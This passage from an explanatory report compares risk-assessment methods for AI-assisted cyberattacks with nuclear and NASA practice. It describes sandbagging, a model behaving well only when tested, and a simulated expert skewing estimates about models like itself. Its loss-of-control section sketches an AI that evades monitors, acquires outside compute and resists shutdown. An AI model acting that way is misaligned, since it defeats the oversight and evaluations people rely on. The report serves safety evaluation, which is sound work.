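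The ranges reflect uncertainty in the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. The modellers warn that their method probably understates the contribution of rare, very costly attacks. They also advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Language models as experts

A full panel takes weeks or months, so only the ransomware model had one. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated AI's effect by answering as five invented specialists, including a malware engineer and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert then looked through the answers for implausible values.

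In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies quantities as well as probabilities, so these gaps compound. If the simulated experts put groups, attempts and damage each at half the human figure, their total would be an eighth of the human one. In the full simulation, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

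The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than people's, and were sometimes lower for an AI that could solve harder tasks. In two of the nine models, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The modellers think this was partly because the simulated experts predicted that clumsy AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the modellers had used for the world without AI. Narrowing a range from "probably 10, possibly 100" to "between 8 and 12" lowers the average even if nothing has become safer.

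Jackson and colleagues, who report on a 2026 workshop of 22 experts on AI risk modelling, raise the more basic objection that the AI making the estimates resembles the AI being assessed. In the ransomware model, both are Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its score on Cybench sets the level of the best AI in 2025, and it also estimates how much an AI at that level would help criminals. If it misjudges its own abilities, the error carries into the result. A more capable model might also recognise what the estimate is for and skew its answer. The low totals aren't evidence that this happened, since some human experts were just as cautious, but agreement among five roles played by one model can't rule it out.

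Most checks of simulated experts so far have tested consistency. Their estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points when the modellers switched from one benchmark to another, and in an earlier exercise they agreed with one of two human groups. The two human groups differed, so agreement with a human panel does not show that an estimate is correct. Cooke's approach, in which experts first answer questions with known answers, would be a better test, and simulated experts could answer hundreds of such questions cheaply. The modellers would have to choose questions whose answers were not in the training data.

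### Two other designs

SaferAI's modellers start from known kinds of attack. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues start from the AI system. In their 2025 framework, PRA for AI, assessors go through what the system can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. For each item they ask what harm could follow if the system is good at something, and if it is bad at it. They trace pathways forwards from the system to the harm and backwards from the harm to the system. A simple version of the calculation is

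chance of harm = chance that a capability exists × chance that someone misuses it, if it exists × chance of harm, if someone misuses it

Assessors choose a broad band for likelihood and another for severity, and record the assumptions behind each choice. This systematic search is less likely to miss a danger than a list of familiar attacks, though Murray and colleagues point out that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Broad bands are easier to defend than exact numbers, but they make changes harder to notice. If three probabilities are multiplied and each could lie anywhere in a tenfold band, the result could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

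A third design, which Krystal Jackson and others published earlier in 2026, uses a Bayesian network to ask whether an AI-assisted cyberthreat has crossed a limit that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. Suppose that officials start with a 10% probability that it has. They run a test that gives a warning 80% of the time if the limit has been crossed and 20% of the time if it hasn't. A warning raises the probability to

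0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

A second, independent warning would raise the probability to 64%. If both tests used similar prompts, the second warning should count for less, and the modellers can add the shared prompts to the network as a common cause. They can also add defences. But the network can require many estimates. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, probabilities, one for each combination of causes, unless the modellers simplify. Jackson and colleagues add that an ordinary Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

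### What can be tested now

The workshop participants did not agree on how much validation is enough for a model of events that have never happened, but they suggested ways to test parts of such a model.

The most direct test is an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with an AI's help and others attempt it without. A trial could check the ransomware model's claim about a single step, but it would need to be large. If AI raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, researchers need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a trial would not measure how many criminals will take up hacking or how a defender would respond. Nobody can run a realistic trial with a hostile state's best hackers, and a trial can only measure an AI that already exists. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such trials, which would at least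 stop modellers from adjusting the model to fit the results.

Past losses can test a model's whole chain of estimates, but only for the world without AI. In the ransomware model, ten groups with 100 people in total collect about $21 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in this business earned as much per head, the total would be about $600 million. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransoms in 2024. This is encouraging, but the figure of 3,000 people is the modellers' own guess, and the comparison leaves out recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the modelled damage.

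A model's total can look right even when some of its inputs are wrong. To test their review process, the modellers warned one expert that some values might be false, then gave him twelve probabilities, three of which they had altered. They had raised two, from 50% to 85% and from 70% to 90%, and lowered the third from 90% to 25%. He objected to all three, though only mildly to the first two. If he had missed them, the estimated chance of a successful attack would have fallen only from 6.4% to 3.9%, because the errors partly cancelled. Comparing the model's results with ransom totals would probably not have revealed them.

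Records from after AI became common could in principle test its predicted effect, but other changes could easily hide a doubling caused by AI. In the surveys the modellers use, the average ransom halved in a single year. The one effect the modellers expect to be visible is an increase in attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. But the simulated experts' most likely figure rises only from 200 attacks a year to 250, in a range from 72 to 712, so hardly any observation would contradict the prediction.

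Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model's ranking of results may be more reliable than its estimates of their size. Two models could disagree about the yearly damage and still agree on which of three countermeasures helps most. Modellers can test this by varying the inputs and checking whether the ranking changes. In a chain where every step is necessary, however, halving the probability of any step halves the total risk, so the ranking depends on which steps defenders can make harder, and at what cost. SaferAI's models leave out these costs.

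Agreement between models with different structures is also some evidence that their results are right, for the same reason that model averaging is useful. But a Bayesian network and a SaferAI model of the same attack would probably both use MITRE ATT&CK, the same industry surveys and some of the same few experts, so they could share the same errors.

### Steps that succeed together

An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modellers who treat these steps as independent will underestimate the chance that both succeed, just as they would underestimate the chance that two safety systems sharing a battery both fail.

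If an attack has five independent steps, each of which succeeds half the time on average, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. Now suppose that half the attackers have an AI that makes every step succeed 90% of the time, and the other half succeed at each step only 10% of the time. The average for each step is still 50%, but the whole attack succeeds 30% of the time, nearly ten times as often.

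SaferAI's modellers deal with this by asking experts for the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one did. In the example, the right answers would be 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%, which multiply to the correct 30%. The later figures are higher because attackers who have got that far probably have the better AI. The method is sound if experts can answer that way, but an expert who has only seen statistics for separate steps will tend to say 50% each time. An uplift trial that tests each step with different people would make the same mistake.

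The modellers also leave out the link between attack success and the number of attackers, although they expect easier attacks to attract more criminals. Modelling every such link quickly becomes impractical, because five parameters have ten pairs that might be connected and ten parameters have 45.

### Missing scenarios and changing opponents

Workshop participants thought that many current models give only a lower limit on risk, because they cover a small share of the ways harm could happen. A lower limit can still help compare two dangers, but it can't show that an AI is safe enough.

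SaferAI's way of choosing scenarios is likely to leave out attacks that only become possible with AI. The modellers removed amateur attacks on critical infrastructure because amateurs generally can't carry them out. That is a reasonable judgement about the past, but AI might give amateurs this ability. Such attacks would be hard to estimate even if the modellers had kept them, because the model multiplies the number of attacks without AI by a factor. If that number is zero, the result is zero whatever the factor, so the experts would have to invent an absolute number.

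Attackers also change their methods. If firms fixed every flaw in their public-facing software, criminals would switch to stolen passwords, which one survey found to be about as common a way into firms of this size, yet the ransomware model would put the loss at zero. Defenders adapt too, but SaferAI's modellers leave out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. They also assume that criminals always get past the AI's own safeguards. Both choices raise the estimate, while the missing scenarios lower it, and there is no way to tell which error is larger.

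Modellers could add defenders' responses and let them change over time, but each response needs its own estimates. They could also rebuild the model often, but participants doubted that the field has enough people to keep up.

### Estimating the parts or the total

An expert could instead estimate the yearly loss directly. Murray and colleagues give arguments for both approaches. Questions about separate steps are easier to answer, match the narrow skills that benchmarks test, and show where experts disagree. But an expert who estimates the total can allow for routes to harm that the model leaves out. Experts who estimate separate steps may also be imagining different attacks, in which case the product of their estimates describes none of them.

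Breaking a question into steps helps against random mistakes but makes a consistent bias worse. Suppose that nine probabilities are multiplied together and each is wrong by a factor of about 1.2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.7. If an expert is too cautious about every step, the product is wrong by a factor of about five.

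Whether to estimate a risk from its parts or from its total depends largely on which has better data. Rasmussen's team had data on pumps and valves but none on meltdowns, so building up from the parts made sense. Ransomware is nearly the reverse, because analysts can count ransom payments, but criminals publish almost nothing about their failed attempts, and data on the success of individual steps are rare. The total is therefore the better starting point for estimating risk without AI, though the steps are still useful for working out what AI might change. SaferAI's modellers similarly stop dividing a step when there are data on its outcome but not on how it happens.

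### Belief and plausibility

Both approaches end in probabilities, which Lohn considers a poor way to describe ignorance. For the die with one star, two blank faces and three hidden ones, he would report three numbers that add up to one:

[evidence for, evidence against, ignorance] = [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]

Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third. Lohn accepts that cyberattacks are common enough for ordinary probabilities to work in many cases, but his argument is mainly about dangers with no history. In one study, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability of AI causing extinction by 2100, and Lohn presumes that their confidence in the evidence for it was much lower.

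An analyst can also discount an expert's opinion. If an expert claims to be 20% certain of a catastrophe and 80% certain there won't be one, and the analyst considers them 30% reliable, the analyst assigns 6% to catastrophe, 24% to no catastrophe, and the remaining 70% to ignorance, which is not evidence of safety.

One objection is that probability can already describe ignorance. If each hidden face is given a one-in-three chance of having a star, the true chance of rolling a star is one in six with 30% probability, two in six with 44%, three in six with 22% and four in six with 4%. The average is still one in three, and the spread shows how much is unknown. Reactor analysts do this when they put a range around a core damage frequency. The weakness of this approach is that there is little evidence for the one-in-three chance given to each hidden face, an assumption Lohn's version does not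 need.

Combining experts is harder. Under the standard rule, an analyst multiplies the experts' numbers, throws out the combinations that contradict each other, and rescales the rest. Take the sceptical and concerned groups of forecasters from earlier, who put extinction at 0.1% and 25%, and suppose that neither admits any ignorance. The rule gives

0.001 × 0.25 ÷ (0.001 × 0.25 + 0.999 × 0.75) ≈ 0.03%

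The combined estimate is lower than either group's because the rule treats their opinions as separate pieces of evidence for safety. Treating them as separate is wrong if the groups have read the same papers.

An expert can also avoid being wrong by always answering [0, 0, 1], but that answer doesn't help anyone decide whether to release a model. These objections don't defeat Lohn's smaller proposal, which is to ask two extra questions: how strong is the evidence that the harm will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? The answers would at least show whether a low estimate comes from good evidence of safety or from a lack of evidence.

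### A model of losing control

In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI might act against its developer's wishes, get past the monitors, gain computing power outside the developer's control, and resist being shut down. SaferAI's modellers think their method could cover this, but they note that there is no AI-free baseline to compare it with. There is also no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of cyberattack techniques, and no base rate for any of the steps.

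The tests that work for ransomware mostly fail when the AI itself is the attacker. Uplift trials don't apply, because they compare people with and without AI. Developers can instead tempt a model to misbehave in a simulation, but this works only if the model doesn't recognise the test. There are no past losses to count, and by the rule of three, even three years without a loss of control would be compatible with an average of one a year. The next AI might also behave differently from the last. Simulated experts are least trustworthy here, because they would be estimating whether models like themselves can be trusted.

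The shared cause is also worse. Murray and colleagues mention sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. Sandbagging would make estimates too low at every step. Suppose that four safeguards each fail once in ten tests. If they are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has been hiding what it can do, and that each safeguard would then fail half the time. The chance that all four fail becomes

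0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.0032

or about one in 310. Nearly all of it comes from the 5%, which is a guess.

The ranking of priorities is more robust than the estimate of total risk. Making every safeguard ten times more reliable in tests, without changing how it performs against a model that hides its abilities, would reduce the risk only to one in 320. Halving the chance of hidden abilities would reduce it to about one in 600. Hidden abilities account for most of the risk unless their probability is below about one in 600. A developer could therefore reasonably work on detecting sandbagging without knowing whether the assumed 5% probability of hidden abilities should be 1% or 20%, though this depends on how badly the safeguards would perform against such a model.

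Lohn's numbers give a range too wide for a regulator to use in setting a limit. If the evidence for each of four independent steps were [0.01, 0.04, 0.95] (for, against and uncommitted), the belief that all four would happen would be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million, and the plausibility would be 0.96⁴, or 85%. But the chain can't be more plausible than its least plausible step, so good evidence that one step is unlikely would greatly lower the upper figure. If 3,000 serious attempts to escape a test environment all failed, the rule of three would put the chance of escape below one in 1,000 per attempt, however likely the other steps were. This bound would apply to the released model only if the attempts came from a model at least as capable, and that model was really trying to escape.

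## What each kind of decision requires of a risk model

Reactor regulators could not confirm a plant's core damage frequency from experience, so they limited PRA's role in their decisions. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174, covers requests to change a licensed plant, for example by testing a pump less often.

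The owner has to satisfy five principles. The change must comply with the regulations (unless the owner is asking for an exemption), fit with the plant's layered defences, keep sufficient safety margins, and raise risk only slightly, if at all. The owner must also monitor its effects. PRA mainly helps with the principle about risk, and the owner must satisfy the other four even if the PRA gives a low risk estimate.

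The NRC calls the layers defence in depth. A robust design makes disturbances rare, safeguards stop a disturbance from damaging the fuel, a containment building holds in radioactive material, and evacuation plans protect people nearby. The layers also give some protection against failures that nobody has foreseen and that no PRA can therefore include. The NRC acknowledges that it could in theory have allowed larger increases in risk. It chose a stricter policy because of the uncertainties and the new safety problems that keep appearing even in a mature industry.

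### Judging the change and the total

The NRC looks first at how much a change would raise the core damage frequency.

| Increase per reactor-year | NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Considers the change without requiring a calculation of the total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

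The limits for large early releases of radioactive material are ten times lower. The NRC describes the lines between the bands as "intentionally blurry", and its staff examine a result more closely the nearer it is to a line.

A model can estimate a change in risk much more accurately than the total risk. Suppose an analyst treats the invented plant's two safeguards as independent, although they share a battery. The owner proposes two changes. One would make the first safeguard's own parts less reliable, raising its failures from 1 to 1.5 per 100 demands. The other would double the battery's failure rate.

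| Accidents per million years | Analyst's model | With the shared battery |
|---|---|---|
| Total before any change | 10 | 108 |
| Increase from less reliable parts | 5 | 4.5 |
| Increase from a less reliable battery | 2 | 100 |

The analyst underestimates the total by a factor of 11 but gets the effect of the less reliable parts almost right. The analyst's estimate of the battery change's effect is too low by a factor of nearly 50, because that change affects what the model leaves out. The true total is already above 1 in 10,000, and the battery change is ten times larger than the NRC would normally consider. The analyst's estimates would make both changes seem to fall in the middle band of the NRC's scale, at a plant with an acceptable total.

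The NRC therefore also requires the owner to judge, without relying on the PRA, whether a change makes any shared cause of failure more likely or weakens a defence against one. An engineer who asks that question has a good chance of finding the battery.

### Peer review against a published standard

The NRC also needs grounds for accepting the PRA itself. The agency's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) bases acceptance on its own technical positions, a standard published by two engineering societies, and peer review. Qualified reviewers compare the PRA with the standard's requirements and record its strengths and weaknesses. NRC staff can then skip an in-depth review and focus on key assumptions and the weaknesses that matter for the decision. The industry's trade association wrote the peer review procedure, which the NRC endorsed.

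Peer review can catch a missing hazard or a badly supported failure rate, but it is less likely to catch a mistake shared by the analysts, the reviewers and the standard.

Standards also take a long time to develop. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* covers newer kinds of reactor. The NRC issued it for trial use in 2022, 47 years after the *Reactor Safety Study*. The trial period ended in May 2024, and in 2026 the NRC reissued the guide for trial use again, with minimal changes.

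### NASA's grades for a simulation

NASA wrote its standard for simulations partly in response to the loss of the shuttle Columbia, where engineers had used the Crater formula far outside its tested range. The first full version came out in 2008, and the current one is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), or NASA-STD-7009B. In a handbook on the standard, NASA (2026) explains that commercial aviation can use many hours of flight tests to reduce the risk of relying on models. NASA depends more on models because it often builds one-of-a-kind systems and can do little testing of them in real conditions. The standard is binding only where a programme or office formally adopts it.

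Engineers first rate the possible consequences of a wrong decision, from negligible to catastrophic, and the simulation's influence on the decision, from negligible to controlling. The influence is controlling when there is no other evidence. If it is controlling and the consequences are moderate or worse, NASA considers the simulation a clear candidate for the full standard.

They then grade eleven factors from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. Five concern how a team built the simulation, and six concern a particular use of it.

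| Factor | Question |
|---|---|
| **Building the simulation** | |
| Data pedigree | Where did the data behind the model come from, and how good are they? |
| Verification | Did the team implement the model correctly? |
| Validation | Do the results match measurements, and how similar was the measured system to the real one? |
| Technical review | Who reviewed the work, and how independent were they? |
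| Process and product management | How well did the team control its methods and versions? |
| **Using the simulation** | |
| Use assessment | How close is this use to the permitted uses and to earlier successful ones? |
| Input pedigree | Where did the inputs for this run come from? |
| Uncertainty characterisation | What makes the result uncertain, and by how much? |
| Results robustness | How sensitive is the result to its inputs and assumptions? |
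| Technical review | Who reviewed this analysis? |
| Process and product management | How well did the analysts control their work? |

For validation, a score of 4 requires every output to agree with measurements of the real system, in its real environment and across its full range of operation. A 2 requires some important outputs to agree with measurements of a similar system, and a 1 requires only that the concept is sound. SaferAI's ransomware model might score a 2 for its estimate without AI, since its ransom total is roughly in line with recorded payments. Its estimate of what AI adds would score 1 at best. For use assessment, Crater could not have scored more than 1, because a 2 requires the use to be within the model's limits.

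NASA warns against combining the grades, so a high grade for record-keeping can't make up for missing validation. The scale assesses how rigorously people did the work, so even a full set of high grades does not measure accuracy. NASA (2010) stressed in a presentation that an earlier version of the scale "does not purport to measure credibility". In 2008, five of NASA's ten centres did not agree to the proposed standard.

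### Finding weak points and ranking fixes

Finding weak points demands the least of a risk model, because engineers can check a suspected weakness directly. Siu and colleagues note that analysts did most early reactor PRAs in anticipation of accidents, not in response to them. Owners and regulators acted on the findings even when these contradicted accepted opinion and everyone knew the models were imperfect. The 1975 study, for example, showed the importance of a backup water supply that had not counted as a safety system. An owner could inspect its pumps without accepting the estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

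AI risk models are already good enough to guide a search for problems. The previous section's calculation with four safeguards gave developers a reason to look for hidden abilities, whatever the true probability. An automated audit of simulated conversations can find new kinds of misbehaviour, which people can then confirm by reading the transcripts. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI's tests, for example, did not reveal some of the ways a model built for long tasks later misbehaved.

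Ranking fixes is harder, because the errors need to be similar for every item on the list. The NRC warns that analysts often treat minor hazards more pessimistically than major ones. Suppose pump failures contribute 2 in a million to a plant's risk and fires contribute 1 in a million, but the analysts overestimate the fire risk fivefold. The total is then too high, which is cautious, but the owner will spend on fire protection first even though pumps matter more. Reactor analysts are expected to know where such biases lie and to check whether other reasonable assumptions would change the decision.

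Rankings have also justified removing requirements. Siu and colleagues report that the NRC relaxed its rules on controlling combustible gas for some containment types, because PRAs had shown that the required measures would not work in the accidents that contributed most to risk.

Deployment simulation can rank common kinds of misbehaviour by frequency, but not by harm. There is less evidence that scenario models can rank risks. In SaferAI's ransomware model, estimates from human experts and from experts simulated by a language model sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, so using people for one scenario and a language model for another could reverse the ranking. Using the same method for both scenarios would help only if its errors are similar in each.

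### Comparing two versions

A developer deciding whether to replace one AI model with another is in a similar position to an owner applying under Regulatory Guide 1.174. If a simulation overestimates a behaviour by the same proportion in both models, it will still correctly show which model is worse.

There is some evidence that this works for ordinary chat. OpenAI's simulation nearly always predicted the direction of large changes in harmful content correctly, but did little better than guessing on smaller ones. So it can detect a large deterioration in a common behaviour but can't show that a new model is no worse than the old one. The comparison is least reliable if the new model is better at recognising tests. Like the weaker battery, that change affects something the simulation may not capture, and the new model could look safer because it behaves well only when tested.

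The NRC also considers the cumulative effect of successive changes. If a developer compared each model only with its predecessor and accepted a 10% rise in some kind of misbehaviour each time, the rate would more than double over eight releases. The developer could detect this drift by also comparing each new model with a fixed earlier one.

Scenario models compare a world with an AI system to a world without it, but nobody has yet checked the predicted difference against real harm. Uplift trials could test that difference for single steps of a scenario.

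### Showing that total risk is below a limit

When a risk model is used to compare a plant with a limit, omissions matter as much as errors. The NRC's limit on core damage derives from a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks of death people face. The plant's owner should cover every operating state and every type of hazard, or show that the missing ones would not affect the decision. The comparison uses the mean, and the result should generally stay within the limit under reasonable alternative assumptions. Siu and colleagues emphasise that even then, the PRA is never the sole basis for a decision.

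Reactor analysts also have thousands of reactor-years of operating experience, failure records for individual parts, and PRA calculations for whole safety systems that broadly agreed with operating data. This evidence is still not enough to confirm a total of one in a million.

An AI developer can meet this standard for common misbehaviour. If it promises that a model will invent search results in fewer than one reply in 1,000, it can check that rate in a sample of replies after release, provided people have tested the grader.

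For catastrophic harm, AI developers have almost none of this evidence. They lack an agreed definition of the accident, a reasonably complete list of routes to it, and a record of how safeguards perform against a capable model that is trying to defeat them. If a developer released a model because a simulation estimated a low risk of loss of control, the possible consequences would be catastrophic on NASA's scale and the simulation's influence on the decision would be controlling. Such a decision requires the strongest evidence, but developers have weaker evidence for it than for other kinds of decision.

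A limit could still help show that a deployment is too risky. If a scenario model that leaves out many dangers already puts the risk above the limit, adding the missing ones can only raise the estimate. A developer would then need to show that the model had overestimated the dangers it did include.

### Carrying NASA's margins over to AI

A developer might try to add a margin for the risks its model omits. In the table that Benjamin and colleagues derived from the Shuttle and other rockets, the risk missing from a model is between zero and nine times the risk in it. An AI company that is racing its competitors with technology it doesn't fully understand would seem to belong in the row for a ratio of about 4 or the row for up to 9. If its scenario model put the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 a year, the total would be between one in 2,000 and one in 1,000.

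That calculation is easy, but there is little reason to trust the result. The table allows a margin of zero only after at least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system. OpenAI released four models between March and September 2026 (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra). Delta's engineers could keep the Thor parts that worked, but training a new AI model can change its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace to any part. Monitors and access controls carry over to new models, so some experience still applies, but a more capable model may get past a monitor that stopped its predecessor.

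It is also unclear what counts as one use. Every Shuttle flight included a launch and nearly all included a re-entry, so each tested the vehicle against its main dangers. Most chatbot replies are nowhere near causing a catastrophe, so a billion of them may provide less evidence about catastrophic risk than 125 flights provided about the Shuttle's.

A more basic difference is that AI deployments face attackers. The rockets became safer because engineers removed each hidden danger once it appeared, as when they fixed the tank to stop loose foam from damaging a wing. Attackers respond to a fix by looking for another way in. In the earlier example, a newly discovered wording raised the number of successful requests for weapons help 500-fold, far more than the tenfold rise that a ratio of 9 covers.

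The ratios also came from programmes with enough failures to compare early and late risk. AI has had no catastrophes of the kind that scenario models describe, so nobody can estimate the ratio in the same way. Calculations for particular cases can easily exceed the top of the table. In the example with four safeguards, the possibility of hidden abilities made the risk about 32 times higher, which is a ratio of about 31. If a danger has a probability of zero in the model, no multiplier will raise it.

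NASA's warning signs probably transfer to AI better than its numbers. The signs Benjamin and colleagues list include time pressure, designs scaled up beyond what the organisation understands, and responsibility split between organisations without enough oversight. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organisation supplied data in imperial units and another's software used metric. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it assumed a partner's test environment had no internet connection.

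For common misbehaviour, AI developers can set margins by comparing their past forecasts with the real rates. Multiplying Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts from public chat data by 11 would have put at least about 95% of the real rates at or below the adjusted forecasts. Margins for agents, new capabilities and rare harms would each need their own evidence.

### What AI rules ask for

Jackson and colleagues report that the EU AI Act's Code of Practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models asks signatories both to model systemic risks and to estimate them. Its measure on risk modelling calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define the term, and researchers have not agreed on which methods qualify. Two developers could therefore use very different methods and both claim to comply.

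California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to check their claims. The paper presents this as a way to gather evidence for later rules, since acting too early could entrench bad policies and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, including the incident-reporting duties described earlier.

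Illinois goes further on checking. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). Auditors can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, but unlike reactor reviewers, they have no accepted technical standard for judging the company's estimate of catastrophic risk. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about whether a risk model is adequate, with no agreed way to settle it.

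A standard for AI could start by requiring developers to state what decision a risk model supports, list its scenarios and known omissions, give the source of each number, and show how the result changes under other assumptions. Reviewers could check all of this now. Nobody knows how to calculate an accurate total for catastrophic risk, so developers could not meet a standard that required one.

### Whether a weak number is better than none

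Critics of weak numbers have good evidence. The 1975 study's summary compared reactor accidents with meteor strikes, and the NRC later withdrew its support for the overall estimate. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 without any analysis that could justify it. People can easily repeat a number without its caveats, and those who would question "very unlikely" may accept "one in a million" as a measurement.

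A numerical limit also gives analysts a reason to look for errors selectively. The NRC notes that an analyst would typically refine an approximate model only when the result comes close to a limit. A plant owner who fails can argue that some assumptions were too pessimistic, but has no similar reason to look for optimistic ones after passing. Suppose a plant's true risk is above the limit, and each new analysis has a 30% chance of wrongly putting it below. If the errors are independent, an owner who can run three analyses has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one that passes. The NRC partly guards against this by telling owners to look for harmful effects that the model leaves out.

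A company that releases a model has judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it gives a number or writes down its reasons. Siu and colleagues argue that a well-documented PRA lets a reviewer trace how the inputs lead to the result, find the important assumptions and try others. SaferAI's expert could object to three altered probabilities only because they were written down. The Shuttle managers' figure was badly wrong, but because they had stated it, Feynman could compare it with the record of other rockets.

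This is a good argument for publishing a risk model, but much less so for publishing only its result. A developer who announces a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe without the underlying scenarios, sources and assumptions creates the false assurance that critics fear and gives reviewers nothing to check. The NRC set a better precedent in 1979, when it stopped relying on the 1975 study's overall risk estimate but continued to use its methods. AI regulators could likewise require the full model, use it to find weak points and question assumptions, and refuse to approve a release based on a low overall estimate alone.
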